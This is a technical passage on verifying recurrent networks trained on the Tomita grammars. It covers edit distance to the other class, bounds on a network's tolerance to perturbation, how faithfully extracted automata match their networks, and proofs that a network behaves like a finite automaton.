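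Grammars 2 and 5 accept no strings of odd length, so the average over accepted strings would divide by zero at odd $N$. The limit therefore makes sense only along even $N$. The comparative study states this restriction explicitly for grammar 5.

The first two classes are also less distinct than they look, because the limit is infinite for grammars 3 and 4 as well. Under grammar 4, a rejected string needs at least one substitution for each run of three or more 0s, and a long random string has many such runs. Rejected strings need 1.12 substitutions on average at length 8 and about 14.2 at length 200. The grammar's average edit distance is therefore about 7.6 at length 200, and it keeps growing in proportion to $N$.

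A counting argument covers grammar 3 too. The number of length-$N$ strings that either grammar accepts grows exponentially with a base below 2, and the number of strings within $r$ substitutions of any one string grows only polynomially in $N$. For any fixed $r$, the share of all $2^N$ strings that lie within $r$ substitutions of the language therefore tends to zero, and the average distance over rejected strings eventually exceeds $r$. Wang and colleagues prove only that the limit for these grammars is greater than 1, which is correct but doesn't distinguish them from grammars 1, 2 and 7.

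The number of accepted strings does separate the three groups. It grows at most polynomially for grammars 1, 2 and 7, and exponentially with a base below 2 for grammars 3 and 4. For grammars 5 and 6 it grows in proportion to $2^N$, again leaving out odd lengths for grammar 5. The comparative study bases a second measure, which it calls entropy, on these growth rates.

Average edit distance has a more basic limitation for verification because it is calculated from the grammar alone, without using the network. All five networks tested on grammar 3 faced the same average edit distance, but only the Elman network failed on most positive strings. The measure also does not reliably indicate how hard a grammar is to learn. Grammars 1 and 2 have equal values, yet the researchers recovered the correct automaton much more often from networks trained on grammar 1. They suggest this is because grammar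 1 has a smaller and simpler automaton.

### The exact distance from one string to the other class

For a single string we can ask a more precise question: how many edits does it take to change the correct label of $x$? Write this number as

$$\delta(x) = \min\{\, d(x,x') : \lambda(x') \ne \lambda(x) \,\}.$$

When an automaton supplies the labels, an algorithm can find $\delta(x)$ exactly without listing any neighbours. In *Linear-Space Computation of the Edit-Distance between a String and a Finite Automaton*, Allauzen and Mohri (2009) credit the first such algorithm to Wagner and describe a version that uses little memory.

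The idea is to copy $x$ from left to right, sometimes making a change, while the automaton reads the copy. To continue, we only need to know how many symbols of $x$ we have dealt with, $i$, and which state the automaton is in, $q$. Each pair $(i, q)$ is a point in a graph, and there are four kinds of move:

- Copy the next symbol unchanged. This costs 0, and both $i$ and the state advance.
- Write a different symbol in its place. This costs 1, and both advance.
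- Skip the next symbol of $x$, which deletes it. This costs 1, and only $i$ advances.
- Write an extra symbol, which inserts it. This costs 1, and only the state advances.

The path starts at $(0, q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the automaton's start state. If $x$ is an accepted string of length $n$, the path must end at a point $(n, q)$ where $q$ is a rejecting state. If $x$ is rejected, $q$ must be an accepting state instead. The smallest total weight of any such path is $\delta(x)$.

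The table shows the string 1001 under grammar 4, with only substitutions allowed. The automaton's state records how many 0s the copy ends in so far, or that 000 has already occurred. Each cell gives the fewest substitutions needed to reach that state, and a dash means the state can't be reached.

| Symbols of 1001 processed | No 0 at the end | One 0 | Two 0s | 000 has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
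| none | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1001 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last cell gives $\delta(1001) = 1$. Two paths reach this value, one changing the first 1 to produce 0001 and the other changing the last 1 to produce 1000. For 1111, the last row of the corresponding table is 0, 1, 2, 3, so $\delta(1111) = 3$. Insertions and deletions can't lower this, because the result must contain three 0s and each edit adds at most one.

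In grammar 4, every accepted string of length 3 or more is at most three substitutions from a rejected string, since three substitutions are always enough to write 000 somewhere. Of the 149 accepted strings of length 8, 121 are at distance 1, 27 are at distance 2, and only 11111111 is at distance 3. Rejected strings can be arbitrarily far from an accepted one. For example, a string of 200 0s needs 66 substitutions to remove every 000.

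The calculation is small. For a string of length 200 and the four states of grammar 4, the graph has 804 points and about 4,000 moves. Allauzen and Mohri's algorithm takes time proportional to the product of the string's length, the automaton's size and the logarithm of the number of states. It saves memory by processing the string one position at a time and discarding the results for earlier positions.

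Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, use the same kind of shortest-path calculation to study where networks make mistakes. They produced many of their rejected strings by making a random number of edits to accepted strings. The number of edits is only an upper bound on a string's distance to the language. For example, suppose the language consists of repetitions of 01. Adding 0, 1 and 0 to the end of 0101 takes three edits, but the result, 0101010, is only one edit from the language, because deleting its last symbol gives 010101.

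Butoi and colleagues plotted a transformer's errors against the true distances for two languages: repetitions of 01, and balanced brackets nested at most three deep. The transformer had the most trouble with strings outside the language that were only one or two edits away from it, even though its training data contained many of them. The simple recurrent network and the LSTM classified almost everything correctly, so the researchers left them out of the plot. The plot uses only 50 strings outside each language, but it shows that $\delta(x)$, unlike an average over the whole grammar, can be used to check whether a network's mistakes are concentrated near the boundary between the classes.

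### Why edit distance is not NP-hard

Comparing two strings is a special case of the shortest-path calculation in which the automaton accepts only one string. Its states then correspond to positions in that string, and the graph becomes the table of the standard method, dynamic programming. If $T[i,j]$ is the distance between the first $i$ symbols of $x$ and the first $j$ symbols of $y$, then

$$T[i,j] = \min\big(T[i-1,j]+1,\; T[i,j-1]+1,\; T[i-1,j-1]+c\big),$$

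where $c$ is 0 if $x_i = y_j$ and 1 otherwise. Two strings of length $n$ need about $n^2$ entries, so the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, whereas nobody knows one for any NP-hard problem.

The verification study's remark that edit distance is NP-hard seems to come from a misreading of one of the works it cites. In *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, Backurs and Indyk (2014) ask whether edit distance can be computed in substantially less than $n^2$ time. They prove that an algorithm that runs in time $n^{1.9}$, or $n$ to any other fixed power below 2, would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely used conjecture is, roughly, that no algorithm can decide whether a logical formula with $N$ variables is satisfiable much faster than by trying all $2^N$ assignments. The fastest exact algorithm they mention takes time proportional to $n^2/\log^2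 n$, which is consistent with their theorem.

Their proof needs an alphabet of seven symbols, but *Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds for String Problems and Dynamic Time Warping* (Bringmann and Künnemann, 2015) proves a similar lower bound for binary strings, which the Tomita grammars use.

Quadratic time is an obstacle for very long sequences. Backurs and Indyk cite an estimate that aligning the human and mouse genomes with the standard method would take about 95 years. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for faster approximation algorithms, and *Approximation Schemes for Edit Distance and LCS in Quasi-Strongly Subquadratic Time* (2026) is one example of research on these. But computing each distance faster would not reduce the number of neighbours to check.

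### The grammar's distance and the network's tolerance

The network's maximal tolerable perturbation at $x$, written $\rho(x)$, is the largest distance within which it has no adversarial sample. Neither $\delta(x)$ nor $\rho(x)$ bounds the other, so $\delta(x)$ is not a reliable estimate of $\rho(x)$. Under grammar 4, $\delta(1111) = 3$, yet a network that accepts 1111 and wrongly rejects 1101 has $\rho(1111) = 0$. Under the same grammar, $\delta(1001) = 1$, but a network that never makes a mistake has no adversarial samples at any distance, so its $\rho(1001)$ is infinite.

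Checking the network on strings closer to $x$ than $\delta(x)$ needs no oracle, because these strings all have the same label as $x$. If the network classifies $x$ correctly but changes its answer on one of them, it has made an error. Researchers assume that small changes to an image preserve its label, and for strings they can use the automaton to prove it.

The assumption fails at distance $\delta(x)$, so a network that gives the same answer on every string up to and including that distance must be wrong on at least one of them. For example, the network that learned to reject only 0000 accepts 1001 and all four strings one flip away. Its answer is stable, but it is wrong on two of those strings, 1000 and 0001, because they contain 000.

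The formal definition in the verification study can mislead because it sets the radius of the perturbation set $P(x)$ to $\delta(x)$, on the grounds that an allowed perturbation should not change the correct label. The earlier example network, which classifies 1001, 1101 and 1011 correctly but rejects 1111, counts as robust at 1001 under this definition, because $\delta(1001) = 1$ and the adversarial sample 1111 is two flips away. A search with this cap can find at most the smaller of $\delta(x)$ and $\rho(x)$. For the grammars in the experiment, the researchers' chosen distance of 1 is the only positive distance that stays within the cap for every string.

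With that distance, the experiment could only determine whether $\rho(x)$ was 0 or at least 1. Learning more requires bounding $\rho(x)$ from above and below, and the two bounds need very different kinds of evidence.

### Bounding the tolerance from above

If $x'$ is an adversarial sample at distance $k$ from $x$, then $\rho(x) \le k - 1$. A random search may make seven edits and land on a string whose distance from $x$ is only 3, for the reason that Butoi and colleagues give. Using the number of edits as $k$ would give $\rho(x) \le 6$, while computing the distance gives the tighter bound $\rho(x) \le 2$ with almost no extra computation.

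There may also be a closer error between $x$ and $x'$. If $x'$ differs from $x$ by ten substitutions, 1,022 strings make some but not all of those changes. Running the network on them takes little time, and any string it misclassifies lowers the upper bound, as long as the correct label is the same as for $x$. If none does, a closer adversarial sample may still exist elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

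With an automaton for the grammar and a surrogate for the network, the analyst can use the shortest-path method to search for such errors directly. Each point in the graph now records a position and the states of both automata. For an accepted string, the path must reach a point at the end of the string where the grammar's automaton accepts and the surrogate rejects. The shortest such path gives the nearest adversarial sample of the surrogate, and therefore the surrogate's exact maximal tolerable perturbation.

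This number may not hold for the network. If the network also misclassifies the string that the path produces, the string gives an upper bound on $\rho(x)$. If the network classifies it correctly, the surrogate is inaccurate on that string. If the graph contains no such path, the surrogate has no adversarial samples around $x$, but the network could have some that extraction removed.

### Bounding the tolerance from below

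A lower bound of $r$ holds only if the network correctly classifies every string within distance $r$ that has the same label as $x$. An analyst can check all neighbours at distance 1, then distance 2, and so on, until they find an adversarial sample.

The table shows how quickly the number of strings grows with the radius, for binary strings of length 100 with substitutions only. The second column counts all strings within the radius, and the last two count only those that the grammar accepts. The original string is 100 1s for grammar 4 and four runs of 25 symbols (0s, 1s, 0s, 1s) for grammar 7. Each count includes the original string.

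| Radius | All strings | Accepted by grammar 4 | Accepted by grammar 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 7 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 5,051 | 25 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 166,653 | 63 |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 4,078,469 | 129 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 78,919,013 | 231 |

A computer that ran the network on a million strings per second would take about 80 seconds to get through all the strings within radius 5. It would take more than seven months to get through the roughly 19 trillion strings within radius 10.

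The last column is much smaller because only strings with the same correct label as the original can be adversarial samples. Around the grammar 7 string, the only accepted strings within five substitutions are those whose three boundaries between runs have moved by at most five places in total. An analyst could therefore prove a tolerance of at least 5 by running the network on 231 strings. A program can list these strings by following every path through the grammar's graph that makes at most five substitutions and ends in an accepting state. Each path produces a different string because only substitutions are allowed. Checking only strings with the same label excludes almost no strings around the string of 1s in grammar 4, because changing a few 1s to 0s rarely creates the forbidden substring 000.

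Insertions, deletions and larger alphabets all make the neighbourhoods bigger. A sentence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 199,980 neighbours that differ in one word and about 19 billion that differ in two. Many of those would be ungrammatical or change the meaning, but no automaton exists that could reliably identify them.

When there are too many neighbours to check individually, a lower bound on $\rho(x)$ requires a sound proof that covers all of them. Methods that bound the network directly attempt such proofs, and the largest radius at which a proof succeeds is a lower bound. If the proof fails at the next radius, an adversarial sample may exist there, or the method's bounds may be too loose. For example, if a proof covers radius 2 and the nearest known adversarial sample is at distance 6, then $\rho(x)$ is between 2 and 5. Narrowing that range requires a proof at a larger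 radius or a closer adversarial sample.

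## How closely an extracted automaton matches its network

An extracted automaton's tolerance to perturbation holds for the network only where the two give the same output. Researchers measure the match in two ways. Fidelity is the share of test strings on which the automaton and the network agree. The success rate is the share of extractions that yield the correct automaton for the grammar, which in practice means one that makes no mistakes on a test set. Most experiments report whether the automaton is correct, but verification requires fidelity, because a correct automaton disagrees with its network wherever the network is wrong.

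### 130 extractions per network and grammar

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used clustering to extract automata from second-order networks trained on the Tomita grammars. For each grammar they trained ten networks with different random initial hidden states, partly to answer Kolen's objection that extraction is sensitive to such differences. They ran extraction on each network with every number of clusters $K$ from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per grammar. All 130 succeeded for grammar 1, and half succeeded for grammar 3. The average success rate over the seven grammars was 75%.

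An automaton can't have more states than there are clusters, and grammar 3 needs five states, so the 20 extractions with $K = 3$ or $K = 4$ could not succeed. The networks were also never trained on strings shorter than three symbols, and the extracted automata used extra states to reproduce that restriction. They had six, five and seven states on grammars 3, 4 and 7, where the correct automata have five, four and five. For every grammar except 1 and 2, accuracy was poor when $K$ was below 8, which was the case for five of the 13 values. The 75% figure therefore depends heavily on the range of $K$ that the researchers chose. With a large enough $K$, the initial hidden state made little difference.

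A small $K$ makes the automaton match the network less closely because it puts hidden states that the network treats differently in one cluster. When two transitions then conflict, the extraction drops the rarer one. A large $K$ does less harm because minimisation merges the surplus states.

There is also a reason to expect more clusters than states. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, note that the hidden states of a network built by hand from an automaton form a cluster for each pair of state and symbol, which makes ten for grammar 3. They also tested whether trained networks form meaningful clusters, by running 1,350 networks alongside the correct automata and labelling each hidden state with the automaton's current state. In most cases the clusters matched the labels. They cite Zeng and Smyth's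 earlier finding that the clusters become unstable when the hidden states come from longer strings.

In their comparative study, Wang and colleagues repeated the 130 extractions for all five architectures. Only second-order and multiplicative integration networks (MI-RNNs) yielded correct automata for grammars 5 and 6, although elsewhere in the study Wang and colleagues report perfect automata on grammar 5 only for the second-order networks. The Elman network, the GRU and the LSTM failed on both grammars, even though they had reached 100% accuracy on their training data. The researchers suggest that the gates in a GRU or LSTM can distinguish states that lie too close together for k-means to separate. The LSTM also carries a second vector, the cell state, from step to step. Muškardin and colleagues clustered it together with the hidden vector, but Wang and colleagues mention only the hidden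 vectors, so their clustering may have left out part of the information the LSTM stores.

High accuracy did not mean that an automaton was correct. On grammar 2, the automata extracted from Elman networks were close to 100% accurate on average, but only about 10% were correct. Grammar 2 accepts seven of the 32,764 binary strings with 2 to 14 symbols, so an automaton that rejects everything classifies 99.98% of them correctly.

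### Fidelity after four wrong labels

If a network and its automaton both classify every test string correctly, their fidelity is 1 by definition. For a more informative comparison, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of two accepted and two rejected training strings in their 2018 verification study. They then trained networks on the altered data and extracted automata with $K = 20$. The table gives the fidelity from a single trial for each combination.

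| Grammar | Second-order | Elman | MI-RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks were at least 99% accurate, so a fidelity of 0.40 on grammar 7 means that the automaton was wrong on about 60% of the strings. An automaton that accepted every string or rejected every string, whichever the network did more often, would have matched the network on at least half.

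On grammar 4, the GRU and the MI-RNN had the same accuracy, but the GRU's automaton had a fidelity of 0.99 and the MI-RNN's had 0.69. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from the extraction, although the researchers conclude that the MI-RNN is more sensitive to wrong labels than the other networks. The fidelity of the MI-RNN's automata increased when the researchers raised $K$ from 6 to 30, so a low score may simply mean that $K$ was too small for that network.

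Higher fidelity also did not mean greater robustness. The MI-RNN had the lowest fidelity on all three grammars but had no adversarial samples in the robustness experiment. The Elman network had a fidelity of 1.00 on grammar 3, where it did so badly in that experiment. However, the two experiments used different trained networks, and the fidelity test used much shorter strings.

### Agreement on short strings, disagreement on long ones

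String length can matter a great deal, as a 2017 study by Wang and colleagues shows. After 40 passes through the training data, their second-order networks for grammar 4 classified all the short test strings correctly. On 100,000 random strings of length 200, the same networks classified less than 1% correctly, while the automata extracted from them made no mistakes. The networks and their automata therefore disagreed on more than 99% of the long strings. The table's caption calls these figures errors, but the surrounding text makes sense only if they are accuracies.

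Nearly every random string of that length contains 000, so the networks must have accepted almost everything they should have rejected. An analyst who examined only the automaton would have concluded that the network reliably rejects strings containing 000.

Wang and colleagues also trained two small networks, with nine hidden neurons each, on grammars 3 and 4. Both networks were perfect on short strings, but their automata were incorrect and scored 93% and 98%. As the strings grew from 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more mistakes and the automata made fewer. The researchers explain that strings the grammars reject make up a growing share of the test set, and that the incorrect automata reject most of them too. They see extraction as a possible way to handle long sequences better. The automaton's better performance may suit someone who wants a good classifier, but it is a defect in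 verification, where the automaton should make the same mistakes as the network.

### Clustering against L*

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, compared the two families of extraction methods on a much larger scale. According to their abstract, they trained 3,600 networks and extracted 18,000 automata by clustering and 3,600 by L*. The body of the paper gives 3,200 networks and 16,000 automata by clustering, but that count includes only two of the four Dyck languages they used. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and MI-RNNs in five sizes, each from ten random seeds, and measured stability by how much accuracy varied across the seeds.

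A Dyck language consists of the balanced strings of brackets, here with two, three, six or eight kinds of bracket. These languages are not regular, because brackets can nest to any depth and an automaton can only track a limited depth, so even the best automaton only approximates them.

The results depended on the language and on how well the network had learned it:

| Networks | Clustering | L* |
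|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, Tomita | similar accuracy to L*, mostly under 10 states | similar accuracy to clustering, but over 200 states for some networks on grammar 5 |
| Partly trained, Tomita | fairly stable | no valid automaton from LSTMs and GRUs on grammars 3 and 7, unstable on 5 and 6 |
| Dyck | more accurate, under 50 states | sometimes below 50% accuracy, around 100 states |

L* did not clearly outperform clustering in any of these settings. The choice of method mattered much less for second-order networks on the Dyck languages, where the accuracy of the extracted automata varied by only 0.5 to 3 percentage points across seeds with either method.

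Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the better method, but they measured accuracy on the language instead of agreement with the network. This matters most for the partly trained networks, whose training they stopped once validation accuracy passed 85% and none of which exceeded 90%. A faithful copy of such a network should make about as many mistakes as the network does. If clustering produces an automaton more accurate than the network, the automaton fails to reproduce some of the network's mistakes. The comparison also favoured clustering because the researchers used it to extract five automata of increasing size from each network and kept the one that did best on validation data, whereas L* produced only one.

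The very large automata for grammar 5 may count in favour of L*. L* adds a state only when the network's classifications distinguish it from the others, and grammar 5 needs just four states. An L* automaton with 200 states therefore proves that the network has not learned grammar 5 exactly, even if the network passes every test. An automaton of under ten states extracted from the same network would look more like the grammar but might be less informative about the network.

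On the Dyck languages, by contrast, L* performed poorly. Many LSTMs and GRUs were close to 100% accurate there, so an automaton with less than 50% accuracy must have disagreed with such a network on about half of the test strings. Dave and colleagues observe that L* depended heavily on the first counterexamples it received.

When a network's behaviour is not regular, a learner may keep adding states without finishing. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) point to the alternative algorithm KV, which needs a separate round of learning for each state. The user can stop KV early and still have a usable intermediate automaton. They found that L* needs fewer rounds than KV and depends less on testing.

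### State merging

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) proposes a method that needs neither a preset number of clusters nor equivalence queries. The method builds a tree from a sample of strings, with one state for each distinct prefix, and labels each state as accepting or rejecting according to the network's output for that prefix. It then merges two states if they have the same label and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above $1 - \kappa$. Finally, it minimises the resulting automaton.

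The user chooses the threshold $\kappa$ instead of $K$. With $\kappa = 0.5$ on grammar 2, the method merged too much and produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. With $\kappa = 0.01$, it produced a correct automaton with redundant states, which minimisation removed.

Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on Elman networks, using 300 strings of length 10 to build each tree and 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols to check the result. The method found the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6 in all five runs. On grammar 7 it averaged 99.62% accuracy and found the correct automaton in three of five runs. Their version of k-means extraction, with $K = 20$, was also perfect on grammars 1 to 6 but scored 57% on grammar 7.

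The k-means result on grammars 5 and 6 is surprising, since Wang and colleagues had failed to extract a correct automaton for either from Elman networks. The difference may come from training rather than size, because the earlier networks were at least as large. Merrill and Tsilivis used strings of length 100, gave the network the correct answer after every symbol, and continued training long after it had stopped making mistakes. On grammar 6, they needed far less data to extract the correct automaton from a network trained for 20 epochs than from one trained for two, although both networks were equally accurate. They suggest that further training pushes the hidden values towards the extremes of $-1$ and $1$, so that the network behaves more like a finite-state machine.

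More recent methods differ in how they group hidden states. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* reports 100% fidelity on all seven Tomita grammars. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* still selects the most common transition for each symbol, but also splits a state when its transitions conflict, which could preserve a rare path that extraction would otherwise drop.

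### From average agreement to one neighbourhood

If an automaton and its network agree on all 1,000 random test strings, this shows with 95% confidence only that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of strings from the same distribution. That may be little evidence about adversarial samples. For example, a network for grammar 4 might wrongly reject every string with exactly one 0 but make no other errors, while extraction produces the correct automaton for the grammar.

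There are 16,384 binary strings of length 14, and the two machines disagree on the 14 that contain exactly one 0. Their fidelity on strings of this length is

$$1 - \frac{14}{16384} \approx 99.91\%.$$

The network accepts the string of 14 1s. Each of this string's 14 neighbours at Hamming distance 1 contains exactly one 0. Grammar 4 accepts all of these neighbours but the network rejects them, so every one is an adversarial sample. The surrogate has no adversarial samples at any distance.

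A test on 1,000 random strings of length 14 would have a 43% chance of showing no disagreement, which would give a fidelity of 100%. Testing more accepted strings would barely help, since the expected fidelity would still be 99.88% if half of the test strings came from the 5,768 that the grammar accepts at this length. Longer strings make the problem worse. At length 20, the fidelity on all strings rises to 99.998%, yet every neighbour of the string of 1s is still adversarial.

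High fidelity does support a weaker claim, about most strings. Suppose the machines disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of all binary strings of length $N$. Each string on which they disagree lies within Hamming distance $r$ of only $\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{N}{i}$ strings, including itself. The share of strings with a disagreement somewhere within distance $r$ is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{N}{i}.$$

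In the example, with $r = 1$, this gives about 1.3%. The two machines therefore agree on the string and all its neighbours for at least 98.7% of strings of length 14, so for these strings a robustness result for the surrogate also holds for the network. At length 200, a disagreement rate of 0.1% gives a limit of about 20%, and at distance 2 the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The rate must also be measured on strings of the same length, because a rate from shorter strings can be misleading, as the 2017 networks for grammar 4 show.

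An attacker can choose an input on which the automaton and the network disagree. To certify a particular string using the automaton, we therefore need to know that the two agree on every string in its neighbourhood. Checking this directly requires running the network on all of those strings, and the results, together with the correct labels, already show whether the network has an adversarial sample there.

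## When a network equals a finite automaton, and when this cannot be decided

If an automaton and its network agreed on every string, every robustness result for the automaton would also hold for the network. Establishing this agreement takes a proof, because tests cannot cover infinitely many strings. Whether a proof is possible depends on how the network's hidden states change as it reads a string.

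### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that extraction can produce a finite automaton from a network whose hidden states do not behave like those of an automaton. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Clustering instead puts two hidden vectors in the same state if they are close together.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double the number and drop the integer part. Suppose an observer divides the interval into thirds, A, B and C, and records only the letters. A number in A moves to A or B, one in B to A or C, and one in C to B or C. The rule is deterministic, but each letter seems to be followed at random by one of two letters. Extraction by clustering would have to pick one successor for each letter.

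Smaller regions barely help, because the distance between two nearby numbers doubles at every step. Halving the width of the regions delays the problem by only one step. Two numbers that differ by 0.0001 are about 0.4 apart after 12 steps.

Kolen shows the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three hidden units, which outputs A or B depending on whether its first unit is negative. He started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some of the points produced A and others B. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region in which the network's states move.

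This network is an illustration that reads no input, so it doesn't show that networks trained on regular languages behave this way. In the 2017 extractions from second-order networks, the initial hidden state made little difference once there were enough clusters. But the example shows that closeness alone doesn't prove that two hidden vectors are equivalent.

Kolen's other argument concerns measurement. In the example, an observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record alternates between blocks of r's and blocks of l's of nearly the same length. Wheels of different speeds together produce a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because the blocks can be arbitrarily long and their lengths must match to within one. If the observer adds a third region in the middle, the same wheels produce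 a more complex language that even a context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind of description, cannot generate. Kolen concludes that the researcher's choice of regions determines what kind of machine the system appears to be.

That argument is weaker against verification. A classifier has a fixed output threshold, so it either accepts or rejects each string, however an analyst divides up the hidden states. There is therefore a definite answer to whether the network and a given automaton accept the same language.

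Kolen also grants that the network's true dynamics may not matter to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. This exception does not apply to verification, where the network stays in use.

### Testing whether a network's language is regular

A network that computes with exact real numbers can recognize non-regular languages, which no finite automaton can recognize. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks that learn to process such languages. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, looked for a way to tell whether a given network's language is regular.

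Blair and Pollack's procedure starts by dividing the hidden states that the network can reach into two groups, those where it accepts and those where it rejects. If a symbol takes members of the same group to different groups, the procedure splits that group. It repeats this until no group needs splitting. Two hidden states end up in different groups only if some continuation gives them different outputs, the criterion Kolen demanded. Blair and Pollack prove that if the splitting stops, the resulting automaton matches the network on every string.

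A computer can't carry out this procedure exactly on a continuous space, so Blair and Pollack rounded the hidden states to a grid. They used networks with only two hidden units and ran the procedure on grids of 200 by 200 and 500 by 500 points. They took the language to be regular if the largest automaton had the same size on both grids, and non-regular if it grew sharply on the finer one.

They trained one network on each of Tomita's original sets of example strings. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data. Every network listed already classified its training data correctly.

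| Grammar | Epochs | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in Tomita's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

The networks for grammars 4 and 6 became regular with further training, but those for grammars 2, 3 and 7 were still non-regular after 10,000 epochs. Blair and Pollack suggest that a small network can fit Tomita's sparse examples more easily with a non-regular language than with the intended one, and that fuller training sets might prevent this.

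For the grammar 4 network, the procedure produced automata with up to 2,564 states after 371 epochs of training. One more epoch moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004, and the procedure then produced the correct four-state automaton. Both versions of the network had learned the training data, so training accuracy could not distinguish them.

Blair and Pollack judge the network for grammar 5 to be regular, but its automaton has seven states even after all equivalent states are merged. If that automaton is right, the network has learned a regular language other than grammar 5. The network's hidden states form no obvious clusters, so a method that relies on visible clusters might have failed.

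Blair and Pollack stress that comparing grids gives strong evidence but not a formal proof. The method is also limited to very small networks, because a grid with 200 points per unit would have about $10^{46}$ points for a network with 20 hidden units, the size of some second-order networks in the 2018 comparative study.

### A proof by regions

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, gave extraction a theoretical basis. Suppose a network performs a finite-state computation robustly, meaning that its output stays correct on every string even if noise shifts the hidden state by up to some fixed distance at each step. Casey proved that its hidden states must then fall into separate regions that correspond to the states of the smallest automaton for the task. Blair and Pollack summarise his result as showing that extraction on a fine enough grid will find that automaton.

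To apply the theorem to a trained network, an analyst must already know that the network follows some automaton on all strings despite the noise, which is what verification is supposed to establish.

But the regions themselves suggest a proof that doesn't assume its conclusion. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (the abbreviation means "discrete-time recurrent neural network") lists conditions under which a network behaves exactly like a given automaton. For a network that classifies strings, they amount to the following:

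- Each state $q$ of the automaton has its own region $X_q$ of hidden vectors, and no two regions overlap.
- The network's initial hidden vector lies in the region of the automaton's start state.
- If the automaton moves from $q$ to $q'$ on a symbol, the network's update for that symbol takes every vector in $X_q$ into $X_{q'}$.
- The network accepts at every vector in the region of an accepting state and rejects at every vector in the region of a rejecting state.

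If these conditions hold, the network and the automaton agree on strings of every length, because the network can never leave the region that matches the automaton's current state.

An Elman network with a single hidden unit illustrates this for grammar 1, which accepts only strings of 1s. The unit starts at 1, and the network accepts a string if the unit's final value is positive. The update is $h \mapsto \tanh(3h)$ on the symbol 1 and $h \mapsto \tanh(3h-6)$ on 0. The accepting region is the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, and the rejecting region is the interval from −1.1 to −0.9.

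| Region before | Symbol | Value after | Region required |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 | between 0.990 and 0.998 | accepting |
| accepting | 0 | between −0.998 and −0.990 | rejecting |
| rejecting | 1 | between −0.998 and −0.990 | rejecting |
| rejecting | 0 | between −1 and −0.999 | rejecting |

All four values land in the required region, so this network recognises grammar 1 without error on strings of any length. Every value is at least 0.09 from the edge of its region, so the network remains correct even if noise shifts its hidden value by up to 0.09 after each step.

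Grammar 4 has four states and two symbols, so the analyst would have to prove eight such inclusions and check the output in each of the four regions. Each inclusion concerns a single update, so the amount of work doesn't depend on string length.

Finding regions for a trained network is harder. A k-means cluster contains the vectors that the network visited during extraction, whereas each update must take every point in a region into the next region. In a network with scattered states, like the one for grammar 5, the regions may have complicated shapes. Failing to find regions doesn't prove that none exist. But if the network makes even one mistake, no regions can exist for the correct automaton. None can therefore exist for the Elman network from the 2018 robustness experiment, which misclassified neighbours of most of its positive test strings under grammar 3.

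### Networks built to follow an automaton

A builder can choose weights that keep a network in its regions. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how to do this for any automaton with $n$ states and $m$ symbols. Their second-order network has one neuron for each state and one for the output. The neuron for the current state should be close to 1 and the other state neurons close to 0.

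A single number $H$ sets the strength of all the weights. If the automaton moves from state $j$ to state $i$ on some symbol, the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ for that symbol is $+H$. If the symbol takes the automaton out of state $j$, the weight from neuron $j$ to itself is $-H$, which helps switch that neuron off. The output neuron receives $+H$ for transitions into accepting states and $-H$ for transitions into rejecting states. Every neuron has a bias of $-H/2$, and all other weights are zero.

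The neuron for the next state therefore receives about $-H/2 + H = H/2$, while the others receive about $-H/2$ or less. With $H = 8$, the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns these inputs into about 0.98 for the next state and about 0.02 or less for the others.

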